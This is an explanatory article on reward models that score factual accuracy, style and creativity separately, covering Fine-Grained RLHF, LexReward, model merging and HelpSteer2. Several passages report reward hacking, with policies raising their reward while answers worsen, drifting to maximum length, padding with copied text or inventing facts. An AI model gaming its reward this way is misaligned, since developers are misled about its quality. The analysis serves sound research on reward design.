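# Reward models that score factual accuracy, style and creativity separately

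## Reward models and the case for scoring qualities separately

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a language model to give higher-scoring answers. Most reward models return one number for overall quality. Others score qualities such as factual accuracy, style and creativity separately, so that developers can see what is wrong with an answer and control which qualities training rewards.

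Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) calls them core to modern RLHF and divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and train a reward model on those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn more reward.

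For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had about 80 contractors compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and pick the better one, then trained a reward model to predict their picks. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against that reward model outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

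### Training on pairs of answers

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Its developers add a head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label showing which answer a person preferred.

To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

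$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0 the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of about 73% that people prefer A. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

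The loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores more in the second case, raising B's and lowering A's.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 73%, and the scores have no natural zero. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the loss also doesn't ensure that a 2.0 on one prompt means the same as a 2.0 on another. This is harmless when a single score is used only to rank answers to one prompt. It becomes a problem when someone wants to add an accuracy score to a style score, since two models trained on different sets of choices may use different scales.

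### Selecting answers and training a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which means sampling N answers from the policy, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy.

Training changes the policy, and three algorithms come up again and again. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers, scores them and makes the better ones more likely, while limiting how far any single update can move the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because it adjusts the policy directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. As Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, write it out, answer $i$ gets the advantage

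$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $s_r$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

All of this relies on the reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, but it becomes a poor one when policies are optimized too strongly for its reward. OpenAI trained policies with increasing amounts of this optimization and had people evaluate the resulting summaries. Past a certain point, the summaries got worse as the reward rose. Raising the reward without improving quality is called reward hacking.

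### Comparisons and ratings

A pairwise preference records which of two answers is better, while an absolute rating scores one answer on a scale, say from 1 to 5. Human labels are usually pairwise. *SparseRM* (2025) gives the standard reason, which is that people are more reliable at choosing between two answers than at assigning consistent scores.

Preference pairs leave out information, though. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong. Labellers may also mark on a scale whether A is slightly or much better than B, but developers commonly reduce the mark to "A won" before training. Meta included the strength of preference in the loss for its Llama 2 models, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

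The case for comparing answers in pairs is weaker when a language model does the grading. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added features to answers that the grading model liked but that had nothing to do with quality. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in 9%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a related problem with two small OpenAI models as graders. The absolute scores they gave to the two answers in a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Both models still named winners when forced to choose, but on many near-ties the winner changed from one run to the next.

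Shen and colleagues instead favor pairwise comparisons, arguing that an absolute score has no stable anchor when a prompt has no reference answer. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy twice with their method, once on pairwise comparisons and once on absolute scores. It averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks with comparisons and 57.9 with scores. The gap is sizeable, but the same language model graded the policy in training and judged it on the benchmarks, so some of the gap may reflect a better fit to that model's preferences.

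The choice between rating each answer on its own and comparing it with another matters more when qualities are scored separately. A labeller can count the false statements in an answer without seeing a second one, but rating a poem's originality from 1 to 5 is much harder without another poem for comparison.

### Scalar models, generative models and LLM judges

A scalar reward model returns only a number. A generative reward model writes its assessment in words, and a program extracts the score or verdict from the text. The most common kind, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), is the LLM judge, a language model prompted with instructions for grading or comparing answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) also lists semi-scalar models, which typically have one head for a number and another for a written critique.

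Written reasons make a verdict easier to inspect, but they are not separate scores. An influential judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then to name one winner or a tie. The prompt doesn't specify how heavily to weigh a factual error against a dull opening. *Think Twice* (2025) makes the same complaint about generative reward models in general, saying that most of them write a critique and then reduce it to one overall decision.

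Rubrics go further towards separating qualities. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to check an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these checklists as the reward in reinforcement learning, as an alternative to preference-based rewards, which they consider opaque and prone to spurious correlations. Experts wrote the early rubrics by hand, but this did not scale, and language models now write many of them. Shen and colleagues, for example, had a language model write three to five weighted criteria for every training prompt. Such criteria can change from prompt to prompt, whereas a dimension like factual accuracy keeps the same name and, ideally, the same meaning.

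### What a single score hides

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue. One answer correctly explains that air scatters blue light more than red, but reads like a physics textbook. Another is warm, simple and funny, but gives the wrong reason, that the sky reflects the sea. A grader might give the first answer 9 for accuracy and 3 for style, and the second 3 for accuracy and 9 for style, so both would average 6.

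If these two answers are in a GRPO group with two others that scored 8 and 4, the mean is 6 and the first two each have an advantage of zero. Training then reinforces neither the correct physics of the first nor the good style of the second. Shen and colleagues raise this cancellation as an objection to averaging across criteria, and it applies equally to a reward model that learned to produce the 6 directly.

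A developer also can't tell from the 6 what to fix. They would address the false claim about the sea by giving the policy better sources or penalising false statements, and the textbook prose by changing the examples of tone. *Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this need in search and recommendation systems, where engineers examining a bad result have to find out whether relevance, timeliness or authority was at fault.

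*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the point more abstractly. It argues that qualities still need to be listed separately even if a single large reward model can take them all into account internally, because the policy receives only the model's output. A single score gives the policy one direction in which to improve, and any quality that does not affect the score goes uncontrolled. This seems right for one answer at a time but somewhat overstated for training as a whole, because the same score can reward accuracy on a history question and tone in a letter of condolence. The argument also applies to scoring five qualities and adding them up with fixed weights, since the policy again receives one number. Separate scores help with training only if someone uses them before adding them up, by inspecting them, changing the weights to suit the prompt, or preventing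 good style from compensating for false claims.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether overall scores neglect particular qualities, using models of that time. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and a different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. A regression showed that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The weight on factual errors may be low partly because annotators agreed less about them (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and noisier labels are weaker predictors.

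Hosking and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, in which they told models to answer either assertively or cautiously and checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the tone was assertive. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings can reward a confident tone while its developers believe it is rewarding accuracy.

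A single preference score can also reflect length and formatting. OpenAI's labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies trained on their preferences drifted to the maximum length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict which answer wins in seven preference datasets. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, after controlling for length.

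Separate scores cost more to collect because someone has to label every dimension. They also may not be independent, since an annotator's general impression of an output can affect the score for a specific quality. Psychologists call this the halo effect. When Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that belonged to a different prompt, annotators marked these irrelevant outputs down for factual errors, even though they were no less true than the rest.

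### Three dimensions, three kinds of evidence

Factual accuracy is the extent to which the statements in an answer are true. The evidence for it comes from outside the answer, from documents, databases or measurements, and the verdict should not depend on who is reading. A grader without this evidence has to rely on memory or on how plausible the answer sounds, so an assertive tone can mislead it.

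Style is the manner of an answer, including its tone, wording and format. The RLHF Book gives the example of a user who panics about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warm one opens with sympathy and then gives much the same advice. To choose between them, the grader needs to know the reader, the instructions in the prompt, or a reference corpus (a collection of texts whose style the answer should match), rather than facts about the world. Readers' preferences vary a good deal. Movva and colleagues found that slang and informal language raised an answer's chances of being preferred by 7 points among Reddit users, while a neutral and formal tone raised them by 9 in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics.

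Creativity is originality that somebody finds worthwhile, so scoring it requires evidence about both taste and other answers. Preference data is well suited to judging taste. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what people use "when there is no right answer", and its first example is which poem is better. Originality, however, depends on how an answer compares with the alternatives. A metaphor may look fresh in one poem but appear in every poem the policy writes, and a reward model that scores one poem at a time cannot detect the repetition.

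The choice of answers to compare also limits what a reward model can learn. If both answers in every pair are equally conventional, the labels contain no information about originality. Movva and colleagues saw this kind of limit in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had received the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and varied mostly in content.

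Scoring the qualities separately requires different evidence for each. An accuracy scorer needs something to check against, a style scorer needs a target style, and a creativity scorer needs information about people's tastes and other answers to compare. The three main designs are a separate reward model for each dimension, as in Fine-Grained RLHF; one shared model with several heads, as in ArmoRM; and side-branch models that write analyses of facts, style and other aspects for a final reward model to use, as in the Structural Reward Model.

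## A separate reward model for each dimension

The most direct way to score qualities separately is to train one reward model for each. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this for a question-answering model in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, and called the method Fine-Grained RLHF. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, then trained the policy on a weighted sum of the three scores. The models are small and old by current standards, but the experiments are still useful because the team also varied the weights and removed each reward model in turn.

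### Marking errors instead of picking winners

Each prompt contained a question and several Wikipedia passages with the information needed to answer it. Many questions were ambiguous. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two correct answers, because Robert Borden retired that year and Arthur Meighen succeeded him. One version of the policy answered that Meighen held office from 1920 to 1926, although he was out of office for most of that time.

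Wu and colleagues had 15 crowdworkers mark the errors inside each answer, whereas a preference label can record only that one answer lost to another. The workers looked for text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and for facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also recorded missing information for the answer as a whole.

Workers often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but they mostly agreed on whether a passage contained one. Two workers gave the same verdict on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences (sentences split at commas and semicolons), on factual errors for 92% of sentences, and on completeness for 85% of answers. The team therefore had each reward model score text in the same units. The agreement on completeness is less impressive than it looks, because about 75% of answers were incomplete and two workers guessing at random in those proportions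 would agree 62.5% of the time.

The factuality labels also depend on the relevance labels. Workers checked a piece of text for factual errors only if they had not already marked it as irrelevant, so a false statement that was also off topic counted only as irrelevant. The factuality labels therefore measure whether the relevant parts of an answer are true.

For comparison, the same workers gave ordinary preferences for four answers to each question, comparing all six pairs. Each kind of labelling took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question.

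### Three reward models and one sum

Wu and colleagues built all three reward models on Longformer, a small language model that processes long texts but does not generate text. The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input, and scores each sub-sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it does. The factuality model scores whole sentences the same way, and also takes the Wikipedia passages as input.

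The completeness model returns one number for the whole answer. The team trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 6,821 pairs of answers. A program built these pairs from the workers' corrected answers by comparing how much of the needed passage text each answer covered.

During PPO training, the policy receives a reward for each token $a_t$ (a word or part of a word):

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

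Reward model $k$ divides the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ into $L_k$ pieces and gives piece $j$ the score $R_k(x, y, j)$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ assigns that score to the last token of the piece, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The final term penalises the policy for drifting from its initial version, given the text so far, $s_t$. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

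Wu and colleagues illustrate the sum with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy's answer is that it takes longer, and a second sentence gives the reason as water's lower boiling point there. The false first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, or −0.2 in total. The true second sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality, and the answer then gets another 0.3 for completeness. The separate rewards therefore show which sentence was the problem, whereas a preference model in the same illustration gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35.

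On held-out answers, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs. A single preference model, trained on 14,981 overall judgements, predicted only 57.2% of the workers' choices. Wu and colleagues see this as support for their view that judging a long answer as a whole is harder than checking it for one specific fault.

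That view is plausible, but the four percentages come from different tasks. About 68% of the sentences in the factuality model's training data had no error, so always answering "no error" would be right about as often on similar data. The factuality model beat that by about ten points. Only the completeness and preference models chose between two answers, and the completeness pairs followed a fixed rule, which is probably easier to learn than the opinions of 15 people.

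### How the three rewards changed the policy

The team trained one policy with the three reward models (the fine-grained policy) and another with the preference model, then had workers compare their answers to 200 test questions. The workers preferred the fine-grained policy's answer 61 times and the other policy's 49 times, and called the remaining 90 ties. That gap could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer on completeness, where the fine-grained policy won 39 comparisons and lost 19. It also made fewer factual and relevance errors.

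Some of this improvement may come from more frequent feedback rather than from separating the qualities. Fine-Grained RLHF gives feedback throughout the answer, whereas the preference model gives a single score at the end. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues scored only toxicity and compared a reward after every sentence with a single reward for the whole text. Toxicity, measured on the worst of four outputs per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence-level one. More frequent feedback evidently helps by itself, and the question-answering experiment both increased its frequency and separated the qualities.

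The stronger evidence for separate reward models comes from changing their weights. The team trained three policies with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, keeping the other two weights fixed, and called them "short", "medium" and "long". As the relevance weight fell, average answer length rose from 75 to 99 to 110. The share of sentences that the factuality model accepted rose from 76% to 82% to 86%, while the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model accepted fell from 64% to 51% to 43%.

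The reward formula helps explain why. Suppose the policy copies a true but irrelevant sentence from a passage, and the sentence has no commas or semicolons. With the standard weights, it loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for factuality, a net gain of 0.2 for padding the answer. Raising the relevance weight to 0.4 reduces the gain to 0.1, and lowering it to 0.2 increases the gain to 0.3. The weights also don't reflect each quality's total influence, because the policy receives relevance and factuality rewards for every piece of text but a completeness reward only once.

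Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. The table shows results on the development set. Relevance and factuality are the share of text pieces that the corresponding reward model accepted, and completeness is the average score from its reward model.

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
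| All three reward models | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made many things up. Optimizing only relevance and completeness lowered its factuality score below where it had been before reinforcement learning. These scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they can be too high if the policy has learned to exploit those models, but the team saw the copying and the invented facts in the answers themselves.

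### Legal answers scored for Style, Element and Chain

A more recent system applies the same basic design to much larger models. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to divide the quality of Chinese legal answers into three dimensions:

- **Style** covers precise legal vocabulary, objective wording and sentence structure.
- **Element** covers whether the answer correctly identifies the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision.
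- **Chain** covers whether the reasoning is correct, complete, in a logical order and free of repetition.

Element is the closest of the three dimensions to factual accuracy, though an answer can also lose Element points for leaving something out. The system has no dimension for creativity.

Cai and colleagues had five language models answer each question and scored the five answers against a rubric for each dimension, without asking people to label them. For Style, a program compares the text with authentic court judgments. For Element, an LLM judge scores each of the four components from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer. For Chain, a program checks the reasoning steps if the task prescribes them, and otherwise an LLM judge checks them.

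The team then turned the scores into preference pairs. Some pairs set the best answer against a close runner-up, some a strong answer against a middling one, and others a middling answer against a much worse one. The team trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on each dimension's pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

Rubrics often give several answers the same score, which makes it hard to choose between them. A reward model trained to imitate the rubric scores can separate these answers because it returns a continuous score.

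Cai and colleagues tested how well each scorer selects answers. In the Style test, the scorer must pick an authentic legal text over one written by a language model. In the Element and Chain tests, it must pick the best of five models' answers, and a benchmark then grades its picks. Skywork-Qwen is a general-purpose reward model of the same size, trained on much more data.

| Scorer | Style (% correct) | Element (benchmark score) | Chain (benchmark score) |
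|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice or five-model average | 50.00 | 49.63 | 45.41 |
| Rubric | 79.00 | 60.27 | 47.80 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 78.50 | 68.04 | 50.19 |
| Dimension-specific reward model | 81.75 | 66.32 | 50.46 |
| Merged reward model | 69.75 | 65.77 | 46.84 |

All three dimension-specific models beat the rubrics that supplied their training data, but only two beat the general-purpose model. The Style model is ahead of it by 3.25 points and the Chain model by just 0.27, while the Element model is 1.72 points behind.

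Most of the Element deficit comes from two of the five tasks, predicting the length of a prison sentence (44.7 against 49.8) and analysing cases (59.2 against 64.2). The rubric may be partly responsible, because its judge is not given the correct answer and so can check that an answer gives a prison term more easily than it can check the number of months. A dimension-specific model can therefore score below a general one on its own dimension if the dimension's labels are weak.

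The team also used the reward models to train policies. They first fine-tuned a policy on the answers with the highest rubric scores, then trained it further with GRPO, using either the dimension's reward model or a simpler automatic reward. The automatic reward measured word overlap with a reference text for Style, and whether the final answer was correct for Element and Chain.

| Policy | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
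|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Fine-tuned on the best answers | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| GRPO with the simpler reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| GRPO with the dimension's reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The reward model made a large difference only for Element. On financial calculations, one of the Element tasks, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 89.8% with the reward model but fell to 75.8% with the simpler reward. The improvement in Style is real but partly circular, since half of the Style test measures similarity to authentic judicial texts, which the Style rubric also rewards. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy against Skywork-Qwen either, so their results don't show whether a dimension-specific reward trains a better policy than a strong general one.

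They also trained a separate policy for each dimension and tested each one only on that dimension. Their results therefore don't show whether the policy trained for Style started citing the wrong statutes or the one trained for Element became harder to read. This gap is serious because Wu and colleagues found that qualities missing from the reward can get much worse. It would be easy to fill, since the three policies and the three tests already exist.

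### Merging the three models into one

Running three large reward models is expensive, so Cai and colleagues also tried to combine theirs without further training. They used task arithmetic, which treats what a model learned in fine-tuning as a list of changes to its weights. All three reward models started from the same weights $\theta_0$. If the model for dimension $d$ ended with weights $\theta_d$, its task vector is $\tau_d = \theta_d - \theta_0$. The merged model adds all three sets of changes to the original weights:

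$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{d} \lambda_d \tau_d$$

The coefficient $\lambda_d$ controls how much of each change to include, and Cai and colleagues set it to 1 for every dimension. Developers had merged reward models before. For instance, *DogeRM* (2024) averaged a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned for a particular domain and kept the reward model's output layer.

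The LexReward models looked like good candidates for merging because their task vectors were almost orthogonal, so the changes might be expected not to interfere with one another. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are orthogonal. Its average across weight matrices was at most 0.03 in absolute value, and no matrix exceeded 0.14.

The merged model scored lower than the specialists. Accuracy on Style fell from 81.75% to 69.75%, well below the rubric's 79%. On Chain, the merged model kept only 1.4 of the 5.1 points that the specialist had gained over the five-model average. It nearly matched the specialist only on Element, with 65.77 against 66.32.

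A rough calculation shows why orthogonal changes can still interfere. For small changes to the weights, the merged model's score for an answer is approximately

$$r(\theta_{\text{merged}}) \approx r(\theta_0) + \sum_d \lambda_d \, (g \cdot \tau_d)$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which measures how sensitive that answer's score is to each weight. Each task vector shifts the score by its own $g \cdot \tau_d$, and the shifts add up. The angle between two task vectors doesn't appear in the formula at all.

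Suppose the Style change puts an authentic judgment 0.4 points ahead of an imitation, while the Element and Chain changes put it 0.1 and 0.5 points behind. The merged model then scores the imitation 0.2 points higher, even if every change works as it did before. On this account, the merged model now judges overall quality, so it will score lower on a test of style alone. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged value models, which estimate the reward that an unfinished answer will eventually earn, and similarly related the result to an ensemble of the separate models' outputs.

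The three models may also use different scales, so setting every $\lambda_d$ to 1 does not necessarily give the dimensions equal influence. If the Element model's scores vary more than the others, they will dominate the sum, which would fit the pattern of losses. Or the merge may have damaged the internal features that the Style and Chain models relied on. Running the same tests on the summed scores of the three unmerged models would help distinguish these explanations, but Cai and colleagues do not report this comparison.

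Other research also suggests that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a merge will work. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model for eight text-classification tasks and merged the resulting models in all 28 possible pairs. Cosine similarity did not correlate significantly with the performance lost with any of the five merging methods they used. For four of the methods, the loss did correlate with how similarly the two models represented the same input internally. With only 28 pairs, the study could have missed a weak effect of cosine similarity, and classifiers may behave differently from reward models. Still, comparing internal representations takes little compute and seems a better check before merging.

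Near-orthogonal models sometimes merge well. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained one agent on easy tasks and another on harder ones in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps. The two agents' task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10, and the merged agents performed about as well as one trained on both sets of tasks. However, all of these agents solved only 12 to 16% of 168 test tasks, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The two agents had also learned the same kind of work at different levels of difficulty, so they were less likely to conflict than models trained separately on style and legal reasoning.

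Improving the specialists may not improve the merged model. In experiments on language tasks, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) extended fine-tuning from 256 to 2,048 steps. The specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but accuracy after merging dropped by at least 2.4% with every merging method. A developer who trains each reward model to be as good as possible on its own may therefore end up with a worse merged model.

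Even a perfect merge of this kind would lose much of the benefit of separate reward models, because the merged model returns a single number instead of a score for each dimension. Developers could still train a model for each dimension separately, but they would have to merge the models again to change the weight of one dimension.

### When separate models are worth the cost

The main attraction of separate reward models is that developers can improve or replace one without retraining the others. Wu and colleagues suggest adding fact-checkers or sentiment classifiers in this way. Neither they nor Cai and colleagues tested replacing a model, which would probably require some adjustment because a new factuality model might return scores on a different scale, changing its influence on the sum. Even a small change in influence can matter. In the three relevance settings, changing one weight by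 0.1 was enough to alter the policy's answers noticeably.

A more accurate replacement may not produce a better policy either. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) used Wu and colleagues' dataset to train many versions of the relevance, factuality and completeness models, with accuracy ranging from 49% to 69% for relevance and from 44% to 70% for completeness. It found cases in which a more accurate reward model did not yield a better language model. Developers therefore need to test a new reward model by training a policy with it, which adds considerably to the work of replacing one.

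A clearer advantage of separate labels is agreement between workers, which Wu and colleagues found was higher for each kind of error than for which answer was better overall. They attributed this to more concrete definitions, but someone has to write those definitions for each task. The method also suits some qualities better than others. A worker can underline a false sentence, but would find it much harder to choose which sentence to underline in a dull story.

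The amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the reward models. Wu and colleagues used small ones that took one or two hours each to train and added only about 1% to the policy's training time. LexReward uses three reward models, each as large as the policy. Keeping them in memory takes about 48 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and every answer has to pass through all three. Each dimension also needs its own rubric, training pairs and test. Language models can do much of the labelling, but people still have to check that the rubric measures the right thing.

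Developers can avoid much of this expense by training one model on all the dimensions from the start. *MENLO* (2025), a project on judging whether answers in 47 languages read as if a native speaker had written them, compared the two approaches using a 4-billion-parameter judge. Joint training was more efficient and did about as well as training a judge for each dimension, except on localized factuality. Models also did worst on that dimension before training, and *MENLO* suggests adding search or other tools for it. Factual accuracy is therefore the strongest candidate for a separate model, because it requires evidence that the other dimensions don't need.

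## One model with several scores and learned weights

One language model with several heads can replace a separate reward model for each dimension. The language model, called the backbone, processes the prompt and answer once, and each head returns a score for one dimension. The overall score is a weighted sum of these scores. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models use the same weights for every prompt, while ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, has a gating network that sets the weights according to the prompt.

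### Several ratings from one set of features

The backbone represents text internally as a long list of numbers, called features. The heads use the features at the last token of the answer, which can reflect everything before it. If $f_\theta(x, y)$ is the list of $d$ features for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, a linear layer $W$ with $d \times K$ weights turns it into $K$ scores:

$$\hat{r} = W^\top f_\theta(x, y)$$

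Each score is a weighted sum of the same features, with different weights for each dimension. People or LLM judges supply the actual ratings $r$, and training minimises the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W^\top f_\theta(x, y) - r \rVert^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{r}_k - r_k)^2$$

Suppose annotators rate an answer 4 for correctness and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3.5 and 3. The loss is then 0.25 + 1, or 1.25.

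Squared error ties the scores to the scale of the ratings, whereas Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores from NVIDIA's regression models typically stay within the 0-to-4 range of their labels, while one of its Bradley–Terry models returned scores from −33.5 to 2.65. With regression, developers can compare correctness scores across prompts and add them to verbosity scores on the same scale, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each.

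### HelpSteer2's five attributes and fixed weights

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated 21,362 answers, two for each prompt. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. For each attribute, the table gives the agreement between annotators (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), the correlation with helpfulness, and the weight NVIDIA used in a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

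| Attribute | What annotators rated | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | How advanced the language is | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Length and detail, given the request | 0.55 | 0.06 | −0.40 |

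The agreement figures partly reflect selection, since NVIDIA kept the three most similar ratings of each answer and discarded about half of all annotations. Correctness is broader than factual accuracy, because an answer also loses points for missing details. Complexity and verbosity describe parts of style, and none of the listed scores measures creativity.

An example from the annotation guidelines shows how the weights work. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity, so its overall score is 7.6. A full sentence giving the same answer gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 6.7. The shorter answer scores higher because it is more helpful and less verbose, although it gets 0.55 fewer points for complexity.

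NVIDIA found these weights by searching for the values that scored best on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer a higher score. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 88.8%, and a 340-billion-parameter version ranked first in June 2024 with 92.0%. Both results are probably slightly too high, since NVIDIA tuned the weights on the same benchmark.

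For training policies, NVIDIA kept only the weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. PPO training lowered the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness had the largest weight. A policy trained with DPO on pairs selected by the same overall score stayed at 0.63. NVIDIA suspects that PPO made the policy worse at multiple-choice questions, which were rare among the training prompts, so the correctness head may not have caused the drop.

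The additional heads didn't improve NVIDIA's benchmark results either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.4% for one trained on all five attributes. The small difference is not surprising, since helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained the helpfulness model further on preference pairs and extrapolated the resulting weight changes. The final model, which returned a single number, scored 94.1%, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024.

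### Why one set of weights is not enough

Fixed weights apply the same standard to every prompt. With the HelpSteer2 weights, advanced language always adds to the overall score, even when the prompt asks for an explanation that a seven-year-old can understand.

Suppose two answers have the following scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Creativity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

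For a museum label about a meteorite, accuracy matters most, so sensible weights for accuracy, style and creativity might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Answer A then gets 0.63 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.76 and answer B gets 0.65. For a poem about the meteorite, the weights might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Answers with the same three scores as A and B would then get 0.42 and 0.81, so the second would win.

A much smaller change in the weights can also change the ranking. If style keeps a weight of 0.2 and accuracy and creativity share the other 0.8, B ranks above A once creativity's weight exceeds about 0.22. A small error in the weights that the gating network assigns for a prompt can therefore put the wrong answer first, even if every score is right.

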